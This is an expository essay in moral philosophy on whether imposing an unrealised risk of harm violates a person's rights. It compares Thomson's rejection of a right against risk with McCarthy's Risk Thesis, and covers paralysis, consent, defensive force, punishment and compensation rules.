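# Whether exposing people to a risk of harm violates their rights

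## The question, and the ideas needed to ask it

The ethics of risk imposition is the branch of moral philosophy that studies acts that might or might not harm other people. Drivers, surgeons and factory owners perform such acts every day, and usually nobody gets hurt. Philosophers ask when these acts are permissible. They are more sharply divided on the narrower question of whether exposing someone to a risk of harm violates that person's rights when no harm results.

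The standard case is a game of Russian roulette. In Martin Smith's version, from *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024), one person puts a single bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping person's head, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper feels nothing and never learns what happened. If the gun had six chambers, the chance of death was one in six. All sides agree that the player acted wrongly. It is harder to say which of the sleeper's rights the player infringed. The player killed and injured nobody, so the obvious candidate, a right not to be killed or injured by other people, does not seem to fit.

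Smith thinks the act still looks like a rights infringement. No amount of amusement, for the player or for a crowd of onlookers, could justify it. A bystander could use force, even extreme force, to stop it, and the state could punish the player afterwards. Smith treats these as signs of a rights infringement but admits that they are defeasible. In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) held instead that the player acts wrongly, but that we don't need to appeal to a right of the sleeper's to explain why.

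### Rights, and the difference between doing wrong and wronging someone

People use the word "right" for many things, including permissions, legal powers and whole bundles such as the right to liberty. The dispute about risk concerns only one kind, which the American legal theorist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, writing in 1913, called a right "in the strictest sense", or a claim. On Hohfeld's definition, which Thomson adopts, X has a right against Y that something be the case if and only if Y has a duty toward X that Y fulfils if and only if it is the case. Suppose Anna owns a field and Ben has no permission to cross it. Anna has a right against Ben that he stay off, and Ben has a duty toward Anna to stay off. A right in this sense always holds against somebody, and the corresponding duty has a direction, in that Ben owes it to Anna rather than to the village or to morality at large.

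The direction matters because people can act wrongly without wronging anyone. In Thomson's example, Alfred and Bert are taking notes at a lecture when Alfred's only pencil breaks. Bert has plenty of pencils and ought to lend him one. But neither Alfred nor anyone else has a right to the loan, so if Bert refuses, he behaves badly without infringing any right. Thomson says that one person has "wronged" another only if they have violated one of the other's rights. She concedes that this is stricter than ordinary speech, in which I might wrong you merely by believing that you killed Cock Robin.

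The roulette player's act is obviously far worse than Bert's. The dispute is over whether, like Bert's, it infringes no right, despite being a grave wrong, or whether it infringes one, as trespass and assault do.

Thomson has a right that you not break her nose. Other things being equal, it follows that you ought not to break it, that she may defend herself if you try, that you should pay her medical bills if you succeed, and that there ought to be laws on the matter. Rights are worth having because of these consequences, and a right against risk would make a difference by having consequences like them.

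### Infringing and violating

A right does not always settle what others may do. *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) gives an example in which you are away on holiday and I suddenly need a small amount of a drug to save my life. You have plenty of it at home. I may take it, even though the drug is yours and you have a right that I leave it alone. In Thomson's vocabulary, to infringe a right is to do what it rules out, and to violate a right is to infringe it when one ought not to. By taking the drug, I infringe your right but do not violate it.

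One might instead say that in such an emergency I infringe no right of yours. McCarthy considers two versions of this view. On the first, your right is only that I not take the drug *impermissibly*, but then the right doesn't help explain when I may take it. On the second, called specificationism, the right itself includes the exceptions. The usual objection is that I ought to compensate you for the drug, though I would owe you nothing if it had not been yours when I took it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives a parallel case in which a starving man eats a pie that you left to cool on the window sill. He may have been entitled to eat it, but he should still apologise, and pay for the pie if he can.

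*Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* rejects the step from infringement to debt, partly because blameless infringements are a problem for it. But the medicine case includes other evidence, besides the debt, that you kept your right. It would have been wrong for me to take the drug only for a little pleasure. It would also have been wrong, however ill I was, if you had needed the drug to save your own life. Your ownership limited what I could do all along, and the simplest explanation is that you kept your right.

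Anyone who believes in a right against risk needs the distinction between infringing a right and violating it. If every infringement were a violation, a right against all risk would forbid driving, cooking and most other ordinary activities. With the distinction, one can hold that a driver infringes the rights of people who live along the road and still think the trip permissible.

A *deontological constraint* is a moral rule against treating people in certain ways, even when doing so would produce more good overall. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the patient's organs. Many deontologists think such constraints come from the rights of the person who would be treated that way.

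*Threshold deontology* is the view that constraints hold unless enough is at stake. Rawling's *Deontology* calls these "threshold constraints". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), nobody may torture an innocent person to save two lives, but someone may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies between those numbers. Some threshold deontologists set the same threshold for every constraint, while others set a higher threshold for graver wrongs.

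### Risk without injury

A *pure risk imposition* exposes someone to a risk that causes no injury, fear or disruption. The roulette case is pure because the sleeper sleeps through it. If the click of the hammer had woken the sleeper, they might have been terrified, slept badly for weeks and bought a new lock, and they could have complained about those effects. If exposing people to risk is wrong in itself, the distress that sometimes follows cannot be what makes it wrong, according to a review of an article by the legal philosopher John Oberdiek in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. Philosophers use pure cases to separate the risk from the distress. Some, including Oberdiek, argue that even a pure risk sets back the person exposed to it in some way. When McCarthy and Smith state the rival positions, though, they both use "harm" to mean roughly death and physical injury, which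 is the relevant sense here.

"Risk" involves a probability of harm, which can be understood in at least three ways. It might be the real chance, which depends on how the world is arranged, whether or not anybody knows it. It might be the evidence-relative probability, which a reasonable person would arrive at from the available evidence. Or it might be how likely the agent believes the harm to be.

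In the roulette case, these three kinds of probability can differ. Suppose the cylinder has stopped with an empty chamber in line with the barrel. The real chance that pulling the trigger will kill anyone is then practically zero. Suppose also that the player has read a horoscope and feels certain that the gun will not fire. The probability according to the player's beliefs is then zero too. But the probability on the evidence is still one in six, which is what horrifies a bystander.

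Thomson describes the opposite case. F comes home at nine, as he always does, and flips the light switch in his hallway. Through a series of coincidences that nobody could have predicted, this causes a small flash of lightning in the house next door, which luckily misses the neighbour. If the coincidences were already in place when F touched the switch, the real chance of harm was high, though it was negligible on any evidence F could have had. Most people would say that F did nothing wrong. Thomson suggests that he did act wrongly but was not at fault, which is hard to believe. She attributes our reluctance to call the act wrong to a lingering wish to tie wrongness to fault.

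The real chance of harm is also hard to determine. According to a second Jotwell review, this one of Oberdiek's fuller account of risk, the same act can be described narrowly or broadly, and the choice greatly changes the resulting "objective probability". Oberdiek therefore defines risk by the evidence that "a reasonable person would use", as Rowe puts it in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* Smith also prefers evidential probability. In *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, Burri (2022) observes that many moral theories make an act's evidence-relative permissibility depend on the size of the risk the agent imposes, though she wants to move away from such figures. It is therefore safest to read "risk" as evidence-relative unless a writer indicates otherwise.

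A related question is whether an act's expected or actual consequences affect its permissibility. McCarthy assumes that only the expected ones do, so if two acts impose equal risks and are otherwise alike, both are permissible or neither is, even if one happens to result in a death. He allows that there is "a lot to be said" for the opposite view but does not discuss it further.

### Three theses

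Thomson gave the main positions the names they still have.

The Harm Thesis: we have a right that others not cause us harm.

The Risk Thesis: we have a right that others not impose any risk of harm on us, however small.

The High-Risk Thesis: we have a right only against risks of harm above some threshold.

Thomson accepts a version of the Harm Thesis, and McCarthy thinks any plausible theory of rights will include something very like it. On the Harm Thesis alone, however, the roulette player infringes no right of the sleeper's. Thomson is content with that result because it is enough for her that the player imposed a high risk of death without good reason.

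If the Risk Thesis is true, the player did infringe a right. But so does anyone who makes toast, since a toaster could start a fire that kills the neighbour. McCarthy still defends the thesis, and uses the difference between infringing and violating a right to explain why making toast is permissible. The High-Risk Thesis is the obvious compromise, if someone can say what counts as a high risk. Smith defends a version in which how high a risk is depends on how much special explanation the harm would call for, not on its probability.

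### What turns on the choice

Everybody condemns the roulette player, but McCarthy thinks there can still be more than a disagreement about words over whether he violates a right. He imagines two people who agree about the permissibility of every act in every circumstance but disagree about which rights people have. In his view, they disagree about which set of rights best explains the verdicts they share. We can therefore examine whether the moral practices that come with rights also apply when someone imposes a risk.

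A researcher may expose a volunteer to radiation in an experiment, but not someone who has refused. A right against such exposure would easily explain the difference, because a person who holds a right can waive it. If people have no such right, we need another reason why the consent of the person exposed matters so much. But nobody thinks motorists must get consent from everyone along their route, which such a right might seem to require. McCarthy replies that the duty to ask lapses when asking would be unduly onerous, as it was when the owner of the medicine was away.

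Compensation seems at first to count against a right not to be exposed to risk. I owe you compensation for the drug I took, but it is unclear what the roulette player owes the sleeper, who has lost nothing. McCarthy acknowledges that in almost every case where one person must compensate another, the first has harmed the second. A defender of a right against risk has to explain why compensation is so rarely owed when no harm follows.

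Defensive force looks like better evidence for such a right, though I doubt that it settles the question. McCarthy points out that we may not use force against just any wrongdoing. Rudeness is wrong, for example, but we may not knock people down for it. He suggests that force is a proper response to impermissible infringements of rights, within limits of proportion. If that is correct, and a bystander may tackle the roulette player, then the player seems to be infringing a right. But the bystander does not know that the chamber is empty, and may be defending the sleeper's right not to be killed, which the Harm Thesis already includes. Thomson finds no simple rule connecting rights with the permissibility of enforcing them. We may sometimes restrain people for their own good when they are about to hurt themselves, even though they threaten nobody's rights.

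McCarthy treats punishment in almost the same way as self-defence. Governments punish people for imposing certain risks, and a right against risk would explain why the offence is against the person exposed. But they can also punish someone for poaching in an empty forest, so punishment alone does not show that the offender wronged anyone in particular.

Whether there is a right against risk also affects who may complain, and when. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an advantage of deontological theories is that they can explain why certain people have the standing to complain of a breach and hold the wrongdoer to account. Suppose a witness tells the sleeper about the game the next morning. If there is a right against risk, the sleeper has had a grievance that nobody else has since the player pulled the trigger. If there is no such right, the sleeper can say only what the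 witness can, that the player behaved abominably. Similarly, if people who live downwind of a badly run chemical plant have a right against the risk, the owner is infringing it before anything leaks, and they can demand as their due that the owner make the plant safe. If they have only a right against harm, they can point to the injury that threatens them, but the owner will have infringed none of their rights if the leak never comes.

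## Thomson's case that only harm infringes a right

Thomson discusses risk at the end of a chapter about harm in *The Realm of Rights*. She has already argued that we have rights against "bodily intrusion", which she calls trespass, and a separate right that others not cause us harm. If you hit a man with a log, you trespass on him, and if the blow injures him, you also infringe his right against harm. If you throw a log into the highway and a man later trips over it and breaks his arm, you have not trespassed on him, because the connection between your throw and his fall is too loose. But you have harmed him, so you have infringed his right against harm.

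She then changes the ending. A landowner clearing logs from his land beside a highway doesn't care where he throws them, and one lands in the road. A man who walks to work that way every morning sees the log in time and doesn't trip. The landowner seems to have acted wrongly. But he neither touched nor harmed the walker, so neither a right against trespass nor a right against harm can explain the wrong.

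If we had a right against risk, we could explain this by saying that the landowner infringed a right of the walker's without a good enough reason. Thomson says such a right would be "a boon to the moral theorist", and she considers one argument that we have it.

### Whether a risk is already a harm

The argument depends on how Thomson defines an "advantage" and a "disadvantage". If I make it more probable that you will get something good for you, Thomson says that I give you an advantage. Its size is the increase in probability multiplied by how good the thing would be for you. A lottery ticket is an advantage, and we are grateful for the gift of one even after it loses. Similarly, if I make it more probable that something bad will happen to you, I put you at a disadvantage, and its size is the expected harm. If we score a bruise at 1 and death at 100,000, a one in 1,000 chance of death is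 a disadvantage of 100, and most people would rather have the bruise.

Suppose that putting people at a disadvantage is a way of harming them. By the Harm Thesis, they have a right that others not put them at a disadvantage. Imposing a risk of harm on people always puts them at a disadvantage. So they have a right that others not impose such risks on them, which is the Risk Thesis.

Thomson calls this a bad argument because she thinks the supposition is false. She imagines playing Russian roulette on a man who does not notice and never finds out, and sees no reason to think she has harmed him. She says that people's preferring a minor harm to a risk of a major one does not make the risk a harm, and she seems right. Before the trigger is pulled, it makes sense to prefer a bruise to a one in six chance of death, because death is so much worse than a bruise. Afterwards, a man who has survived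 unhurt has no reason to wish he had been bruised instead.

Thomson's reply assumes that a harm is something like a bruise, and later philosophers have argued that a risk leaves people worse off in other ways, for example by reducing their autonomy. She also acknowledges that the Risk Thesis could be true even if risks are not harms. The right against trespass that she accepts doesn't depend on harm, since a stranger who handles you while you sleep infringes it without injuring you. She therefore needs other objections to a right against risk.

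### The man in Hong Kong

The walker uses the highway every morning, and a few other people use it now and then. Thomson adds a man who was in Hong Kong on the day in question. He was very unlikely to trip over the log, but he could have changed his plans, flown in, walked along that road and fallen. If imposing any risk, however small, infringes a right, then the landowner infringed a right of this man and of everyone else in the universe who could have got to the highway. Thomson says that "we might well prefer" a theory of rights that avoids this conclusion.

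Thomson puts this objection mildly, and it is not a strong one. It seems absurd that the landowner infringes billions of rights with one throw that hurts nobody. The number of people who have the right can't be the problem, because the Harm Thesis also gives everyone in the world a right that he not injure them. But Thomson accepts some strange infringements herself. In one of her examples, a man remarks to his neighbour on a very hot day, "Hot enough for you?" The neighbour flies into a rage and shoots the mailman in the foot. Thomson holds that the man who made the remark caused the mailman's injury and infringed the mailman's right, though he was not at fault. Given that view, she should not put much weight on how strange it sounds to say that the landowner infringes the rights of a man in Hong Kong.

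The mailman is wounded and the man in Hong Kong is not, but this difference counts against the Risk Thesis only if we already think that such a right protects people from injury rather than from the risk of injury, which is the point in dispute.

### No single harm, and no single size of risk

We could try to separate the walker from the man in Hong Kong by adopting the High-Risk Thesis. Thomson asks how high a risk has to be. The answer must depend on severity as well as probability, since a one in ten chance of death is worse than a one in ten chance of a bruise. In Russian roulette, we know both. If *n* of the gun's *m* chambers are loaded, the player imposes an *n* in *m* chance of death. But the walker might have fallen and bruised himself, broken an arm, or broken his neck and died. Thomson concludes that there is "no such thing as *the* harm" that the landowner risked, and therefore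 no such thing as the size of the risk he imposed.

Thomson is right that there is no single harm, but it doesn't follow that the risk has no size. Suppose the log gave the walker a one in 100 chance of a bruise, a one in 1,000 chance of a broken arm and a one in a million chance of death, and that we score these harms at 1, 100 and 100,000. Multiplying each harm by its probability gives 0.01, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total expected harm of 0.21. These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones with much confidence. But Thomson already combines probability with severity when she defines an advantage, and we can add the results for different harms, as McCarthy does.

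The objection does show that a right against high risks would be peculiar. People can say what they are entitled to when they have a right that nobody break their nose, but this is much harder when the right begins at an expected harm of 0.2 on a scale that nobody has agreed on. That is a reason to doubt any precise threshold, but not to doubt that the sleeper has a right in a case like roulette, where the harm and its probability are both clear.

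### Wrong without infringing a right

If people have no right against risk, Thomson needs another explanation of why Russian roulette is wrong. Her "simplest answer" is that the player imposed a high risk of harm and nothing in the circumstances made that permissible. She does not mention any right of the victim's.

In an example from earlier in the book, Thomson can very probably save one man's life by kicking another man. She kicks him, but the man she hoped to save dies anyway. It is natural to think the kick was still permissible. If so, the mere chance of a benefit can justify infringing a right. Thomson sees no reason to deny that the mere chance of a harm can likewise make an act wrong.

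Thomson admits that she knows of no good argument that the kick was permissible or that it wasn't. She relies on our natural reaction and on the way chances help her with the trolley problem, the puzzle of why a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. Still, the parallel is attractive, because if the chance of a good outcome can count in favour of an act, the chance of a bad outcome should be able to count against it.

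This lets Thomson explain the wrong without appealing to a right, but it does not rule out that the player infringed one, since an act can be wrong for more than one reason. McCarthy tentatively reads her as holding that a theory of rights need not explain risk imposition at all. That seems a fair reading, since her argument is mostly that we can do without a right against risk.

Thomson explains the log case differently. The walker was unlikely to be harmed, even though he took that road every day, so she thinks the risk to him cannot plausibly explain why throwing the log was wrong. On her view, it was wrong because throwing logs into the highway is illegal. Such a law exists partly because the danger to everyone would rise dramatically if people in general could dump their debris there, though lawmakers may also care about traffic and the road's appearance. If the town had set aside a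 stretch of highway for dumping, the landowner would have done nothing wrong by throwing a log there, even if someone chose to walk along it every day.

However, that example changes more than the law, because people who know that a stretch of road is a dumping ground can look out for logs or go another way. If there were no dumping ground and no government to make laws, it would still seem wrong for the landowner to leave a log across a dark path when he could just as easily have left it in his own field. The obvious reason is that somebody could fall over it. Thomson could say so without bringing in rights if she dropped the requirement that the risk be high and held that it is wrong to impose even a low risk on people for no reason at all.

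### An "ought" that does not depend on fault

In one of Thomson's examples, a man flips a light switch that sends a flash of lightning into the house next door, but his neighbour is luckily out of its path. In a companion case, the flash hits the neighbour and burns him badly. Nobody could have predicted this, but Thomson still holds that the man ought not to have flipped the switch and that he infringed his neighbour's right by doing so, though he was not at fault.

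Thomson is using "ought" in what she calls the objective sense, in which what people ought to do does not depend on what they believe, even when they are not to blame for a false belief. Suppose a father, Bloggs, thinks very carefully about how to treat his feverish baby, decides that starving it is best, and does so. The baby dies. Thomson says a doctor might tell him that it wasn't his fault, but would add that he ought to have fed the baby.

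Thomson thinks rights work in the same way. If we knew that flipping the light switch would burn the man's neighbour, it would be odd to tell him that he will violate a right by flipping it only if we warn him. On her view, the neighbour's right is a right not to be burned, whether or not anyone is to blame.

Bernard Williams had pointed out that people feel terrible about harm they have caused without being at fault, and that we would think less of them if they didn't. Thomson extends the point to near misses. The man whose neighbour escaped the flash will lie awake too, thinking that he nearly hurt someone. Thomson doesn't take such regret as a sign that he infringed a right. She imagines finding in the morning that a baby, abandoned on her doorstep overnight without her knowledge, has died of cold. She would shudder at the memory for years, though she had infringed no right of the baby's.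 She suspects that people in these cases regret having failed to do what they ought to have done.

The objective "ought" makes it harder to explain what is wrong with roulette. Thomson counts the risk to the lucky neighbour as high if we treat the coincidences as part of the "stage setting" for the man's act. But if the cylinder has already stopped at an empty chamber when the roulette player pulls the trigger, the empty chamber is part of the stage setting too. The player then imposes no risk on the sleeper and, on Thomson's explanation, does nothing wrong, although he is badly at fault.

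Hardly anyone would accept that. Thomson could avoid it by judging risk by the evidence, but then she could not say that the man at the light switch acted wrongly. It is hard to find one understanding of risk that supports both her verdicts.

### The stove

Thomson had discussed a similar case in her 1983 essay "Imposing Risks". In that case, she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. She claims that she ought not to have caused the death, but that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove. Each claim is plausible by itself, but she caused the death by turning on the stove, so it is hard to see how both can be true.

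In *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006), Michael Zimmerman argues that the two claims cannot both be true. He thinks it was permissible to turn on the stove, so he rejects the claim that Thomson ought not to have caused her neighbour's death.

By 1990, Thomson had accepted a principle that makes it hard to keep both claims. According to her Means Principle, if you have a right that I not do X, and I would be doing X by doing Y, you also have a right that I not do Y. If the neighbour has a right that Thomson not kill him, and she will in fact kill him by turning on the stove, he has a right that she not turn it on. Unless something outweighs that right, she ought to leave the stove off. This matches what she says about the light switch in the same book. She therefore resolves the conflict by keeping the duty not to cause the harm, while Zimmerman keeps the permission to do what seemed harmless.

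Zimmerman's answer is closer to what most people would say about an ordinary evening's cooking, but it is a problem for the Harm Thesis. Thomson holds that having a right consists in a constraint on what others ought to do. If it is false that the cook ought not to have caused the death, and a hot dinner is not important enough to outweigh a life, it is unclear what the neighbour's right not to be killed amounted to. We could say he had a right only that she not do things that would probably kill him, judging by the evidence, but that would be a right against risk.

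How we decide the stove case therefore affects the main dispute. A right against harm alone is easy to accept if what we ought to do depends on what actually happens, but harder to defend if it depends on the evidence. McCarthy notes that in "Imposing Risks" Thomson did not endorse the view that actual consequences are what matter, but cautiously suggested that it was very hard to see what was wrong with it.

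### The argument from compensation

Thomson gave a different argument in "Some Questions about Government Regulation of Behavior", also from 1983. According to McCarthy, she rejected the Risk Thesis there because people who impose a risk that does not result in harm hardly ever owe compensation.

The argument has some force against a right to be free of all risk, but it depends on a close connection between rights and compensation. Suppose Ben walks across Anna's field without her permission and damages nothing. He infringes her right that he stay off, but he owes her at most an apology, not compensation. The roulette player may likewise owe the sleeper no money simply because the sleeper has lost nothing.

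In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson also allows that people can infringe a right without owing compensation. The man who burned his neighbour by flipping a light switch infringed the neighbour's right, but she thinks he need not compensate him. She says that fault is relevant to whether compensation is due, though not conclusive. The roulette player is plainly at fault, so a defender of the Risk Thesis cannot appeal to lack of fault. The defender has to rely instead on the absence of a loss, or on McCarthy's suggestion that a guarantee of payment in the event of injury already compensates for the risk.

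### Whether the victim has a complaint of his own

Thomson mentions the sleeper when she explains why roulette is wrong, but this is not enough to show that the player wronged him. We would also mention Alfred to explain why Bert was wrong to refuse to lend him a pencil, though the refusal infringed no right of Alfred's. On her strict definition of wronging, Thomson must say that the player did not wrong the sleeper.

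This is hard to believe. Smith says the victim would see the act as a violation of his rights, not just as something the player ought not to have done. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2023) also hold that exposing another person to foreseeable, unreasonable risk is an interpersonal wrong whatever its consequences.

Thomson could reply that the sleeper has a right not to be killed, and that the player showed contempt for it. The player was ready to throw away the sleeper's life, which would explain why the sleeper can resent it in a way that other people cannot. But someone who planned the game at home, and gave up only because he couldn't find a bullet, would have shown the same contempt. Yet the sleeper seems to have a further complaint against the man who came into his room and pulled the trigger.

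Thomson has another reply if people can be wronged without anyone violating their rights. Nico Cornell defends this possibility in *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart* (2025), according to Jotwell's review, *Are Wrongs Always Right Violations?* It fits some everyday cases. Bert may well owe Alfred an apology for being so mean about the pencil, even though Alfred had no right to it. Thomson could likewise say that the player wronged the sleeper and owes him an apology, although the player infringed no right. She would only have to give up her strict definition of wronging.

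Consent is harder for Thomson to explain. Cornell identifies the holder of a right partly by the power to waive the corresponding duty, and people do seem to have that power over risks to themselves. A knife-thrower's assistant can agree to have knives thrown around her, but the audience can't agree on her behalf. Thomson can count the assistant's consent among the circumstances that make a high risk permissible, but if the thrower's duty not to endanger the assistant is not owed to her in particular, it is unclear why only her consent will do. Thomson might answer that the assistant is waiving her right not to be harmed, in case a knife hits her. But if every knife misses, the thrower does nothing that this right rules out, so he would not have needed the waiver, yet he would still have acted wrongly if he had thrown the knives without asking her.

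## McCarthy's case that every risk infringes a right

If a knife-thrower's assistant has a right not to be put in danger, that would explain why only she can consent to the act. But it is hard to keep the same right from forbidding almost everything else people do. Ben imposes a small risk of death on everyone he passes when he drives to the shops, and Anna imposes one on her neighbours when she lights her stove. Even staying in bed can endanger others, since a neglected boiler can explode.

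The paralysis problem, as philosophers call it, arises from three claims: that we have a right that others not impose any risk of harm on us, that almost everything people do imposes some risk on somebody, and that infringing a right is never permissible. If all three are true, almost everything people do is impermissible.

*Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a Stockholm University research project led by the philosopher Lisa Hecht, traces the problem to Robert Nozick, who held that rights are absolute and that a right against a risk is as strong as the right against the harm itself. On that view, a driver who passes you safely infringes a right as strong as the one he would infringe by running you over. Dennis McKerlie concluded that a theory of rights "cannot handle risk in a satisfactory way". Even Steigleder (2012), who defends qualified rights against risk in *Risk and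 Rights*, accepts that an unqualified right would require drastic restrictions on freedom and fundamental changes to society.

McCarthy keeps the first two claims and rejects the third, because a person may take an absent owner's medicine to save their own life. He still needs a reason to believe in the right, so he argues that it would explain many of our existing beliefs about when people may impose risks, whose consent they need, when others may stop them by force, and what they owe if someone gets hurt.

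### Weighing the good against the burden

McCarthy takes from Thomson what he calls the Trade-off Idea. Roughly, infringing a right is permissible if the good that would come of it sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. The good must be greater than the burden, and probably much greater. Perhaps at least one person must also gain more than the right-holder loses, so that many tiny gains could not together justify a serious burden on one person. Preventing harm may count for more than providing other benefits. McCarthy leaves these details open.

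McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm. A 0.1 chance of a 10-unit harm is a burden of 1, and so is a 0.01 chance of a 100-unit harm or the certainty of a 1-unit harm. If an act could cause any of several harms, its burden is the sum of the expected harms. For example, if a person has a 0.1 chance of suffering a 10-unit harm and a 0.1 chance of suffering a 20-unit harm, but cannot suffer both, the burden is 3, the same as for a 0.1 chance of a 30-unit harm.

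This gives a sliding scale, on which a heavier burden requires a greater good. Suppose that death is a burden of 1,000,000 units and that the good must be ten times the burden. A one in ten million risk of death is then a burden of 0.1, which is justified if the drive is worth at least 1 unit to the driver. If someone speeding past imposes a risk of one in 10,000, the burden is 100 and the good must be worth at least 1,000. Getting home early is not worth that much, but getting a critically injured passenger to hospital may be. McCarthy places exposing someone to high levels of radiation even higher on the scale, where no amount of good would be enough in normal circumstances.

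These scores are invented, but they show a gap in the theory. If the good only has to be some multiple of the burden, a large enough good will justify anything, including the radiation. To rule out the radiation altogether, McCarthy needs a ceiling, and he does not say what determines it. He therefore seems to need a threshold at the top of the scale, even though he avoids the one that the High-Risk Thesis puts at the bottom.

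The measure also treats a small risk of a grave harm as equal to the certainty of a slight one. If a bruise scores 1 and death scores a million, a one in a million risk of death is as great a burden as a certain bruise. Most people would let Ben go for a drive that imposed that risk of death on a woman living beside the road, but far fewer would let him go if his car were certain to throw up a stone and bruise her. McCarthy allows that an agent's intentions can matter, which is how he deals with Russian roulette played with a million chambers, but Ben intends neither the bruise nor the risk. Unless one of these reactions is mistaken, the good needed to justify a risk depends on more than expected harm.

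Hecht objects instead that the measure ignores how the person exposed feels about risk. On one well-known theory, rights protect people's important interests. Hecht infers that a right's strength should vary with how much its holder values what it protects, and proposes to use the holder's attitude to risk as evidence of how much they value it. To compare people, Stockholm University's project uses an idea from Nozick, the amount of compensation that would make each person indifferent between the risk and safety. Suppose that two people face a one in ten chance of losing $100. One would accept the risk for $10, but the other hates gambling and would want $30. McCarthy's measure gives them the same burden. On Hecht's proposal, the second person has a stronger right, and anyone who exposes him to the risk needs a better reason.

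The project discusses several objections. We rarely know other people's attitudes to risk, and someone could acquire a strong right to a trivial thing by caring about it enormously. The proposal may also be unfair to people who like taking risks. A mountaineer who risks her life every weekend would have a weaker right than her timid neighbour not to be endangered by a careless driver, which is hard to accept. Nor does taking a risk always show that someone cares little about what they might lose. In one of the project's examples, protesters under an oppressive regime risk their freedom to gain more of it.

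### Infringements that hardly matter

The infringements at the bottom of McCarthy's scale are so slight that almost any benefit justifies them. He concedes that driving past someone and imposing a one in ten million risk of death seems to have little moral significance. Thomson objects that the Risk Thesis makes such acts infringements, but McCarthy asks what is wrong with that, since the scale already gives the right answer about whether the driver may go. He suspects that our resistance to the idea of trivial infringements is left over from the belief that rights are absolute.

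The only remaining difficulty McCarthy can think of is that people would respect rights less if there were so many. He doubts this. We probably take risks too lightly at present, especially very small ones imposed on very large numbers of people, and we might take them more seriously if we thought of them as infringements. He suspects that people lose respect for rights in public debate because participants claim a great many and treat each one as absolute. And a right that belongs in the best philosophical theory, even one that we infringe by making toast near our neighbours, need not come up in public argument.

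These replies are reasonable, but they concern how people would come to feel about rights. Smith raises a harder version of the objection, about how much a right must weigh to be a right at all. The medicine example shows that saving a life can justify infringing a right, but not that preferring toast to bread can. Many people who deny that rights are absolute would still say that mere pleasure, or at least trifling pleasure, can never justify infringing one. If they are correct, and making toast infringes a right, then making toast is usually wrong.

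McCarthy could answer with other examples of small infringements for small benefits. On a crowded train, Ben squeezes past a stranger to reach a window seat and brushes her arm without asking. Thomson thinks we have a right against bodily intrusion. If that right covers Ben's touch, he infringes it just to get a view, yet he does nothing wrong. Smith could reply that passengers accept some jostling when they board, or that the right doesn't cover jostling. The second reply would fit his claim that a right against risk doesn't cover ordinary activities. The example therefore doesn't settle whether the Risk Thesis is true, so the case for it depends on what else it explains.

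### Consent, force and punishment

On McCarthy's theory, apart from cases like self-defence, infringing a right is permissible only if the right-holder consents or the good sufficiently outweighs the burden. Scientists who want to expose someone to high levels of radiation need that person's consent because the good is not great enough to justify the exposure without it.

Even when the good is great enough to justify the risk, McCarthy thinks people should normally seek consent first, though they may go ahead if it is refused. Motorists need not ask because doing so would be too onerous. They usually can't know whom they will endanger, and there would be too many people to ask.

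But suppose Anna's only neighbour is standing at the fence when Anna is about to light her stove. Anna knows whom she will put at risk, and asking permission would take five seconds. Nobody thinks she ought to ask. McCarthy would have to say that five seconds is too much trouble for so small a risk. That is plausible, but it means that whether Anna ought to ask depends on the size of the risk as well as the difficulty of asking.

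The stove example also shows when McCarthy thinks people may use force. You may not knock your neighbour down to stop him from lighting his gas stove, even though on the Risk Thesis he is about to infringe your right. McCarthy allows force only against *impermissible* infringements, and cooking dinner is a good enough reason to impose such a tiny risk. A defender of the Risk Thesis can therefore allow people to tackle a roulette player but not a neighbour lighting his stove.

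Another puzzle is that courts usually punish a successful crime more severely than a failed attempt, even when the only difference is luck. Suppose two people each shoot at somebody with an even chance of hitting, and one hits while the other misses. They behaved equally badly, so it seems unfair to punish one of them more.

McCarthy proposes making the *expected* punishment the same, an approach that parallels an argument by the philosopher David Lewis. If the penalty is 4 years for a miss and 20 for a hit, both shooters face an expected sentence of 12 years when they fire. The one who hits has lost a lottery that both entered on the same terms. The law could then punish a more serious attempt by raising the expected sentence. McCarthy uses the same device to explain compensation.

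### Two ways to compensate for a risk

Thomson objected that people who impose a risk without causing harm hardly ever owe compensation. McCarthy thinks they do owe something, because he treats imposing a risk as equivalent to causing a smaller but certain harm when deciding whether an act is permissible. If I owe you compensation for infringing your rights by causing such a harm, there is a strong case that I owe you something similar for the equivalent risk.

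He then describes two rules for compensating someone for a risk. Under the Direct Payment Rule, whoever imposes the risk pays for it whether or not harm follows. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, they pay full compensation if the harm happens, and nothing otherwise. In McCarthy's example, someone faces a one in ten risk of a harm equivalent to losing $100.

| | Harm occurs (1 in 10) | No harm occurs (9 in 10) | Average result |
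|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | −$100 | $0 | −$10 |
| Direct payment of $10 | −$90 | +$10 | $0 |
| Natural Lottery Rule | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Both rules restore the average to zero. The $10 payment is adequate only for someone who doesn't mind gambling with such sums. But a reliable guarantee leaves people no worse off whatever happens, so their attitude to risk doesn't matter. Hecht's objection about expected harm therefore does not apply to the Natural Lottery Rule, as long as money can make up for the harm.

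McCarthy argues that the Natural Lottery Rule should govern most risks because it is far easier to follow. If the risk is one in 10,000, direct payment requires about 10,000 times as many payments as the rule does. It also requires people to find out who imposed a risk on whom and how large it was, whereas the rule requires them to find out only who injured whom. McCarthy calls it a "truly delightful feature" of the rule that nobody needs to know the probability of harm.

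People already do this: they pay when they injure someone and not otherwise. McCarthy can therefore explain why the roulette player owes the sleeper no money. The sleeper was already compensated by a guarantee that he turned out not to need. McCarthy suggests that if the sleeper had woken up terrified, the guarantee would have had to promise him more than the cost of the injury, to make up for the fear as well.

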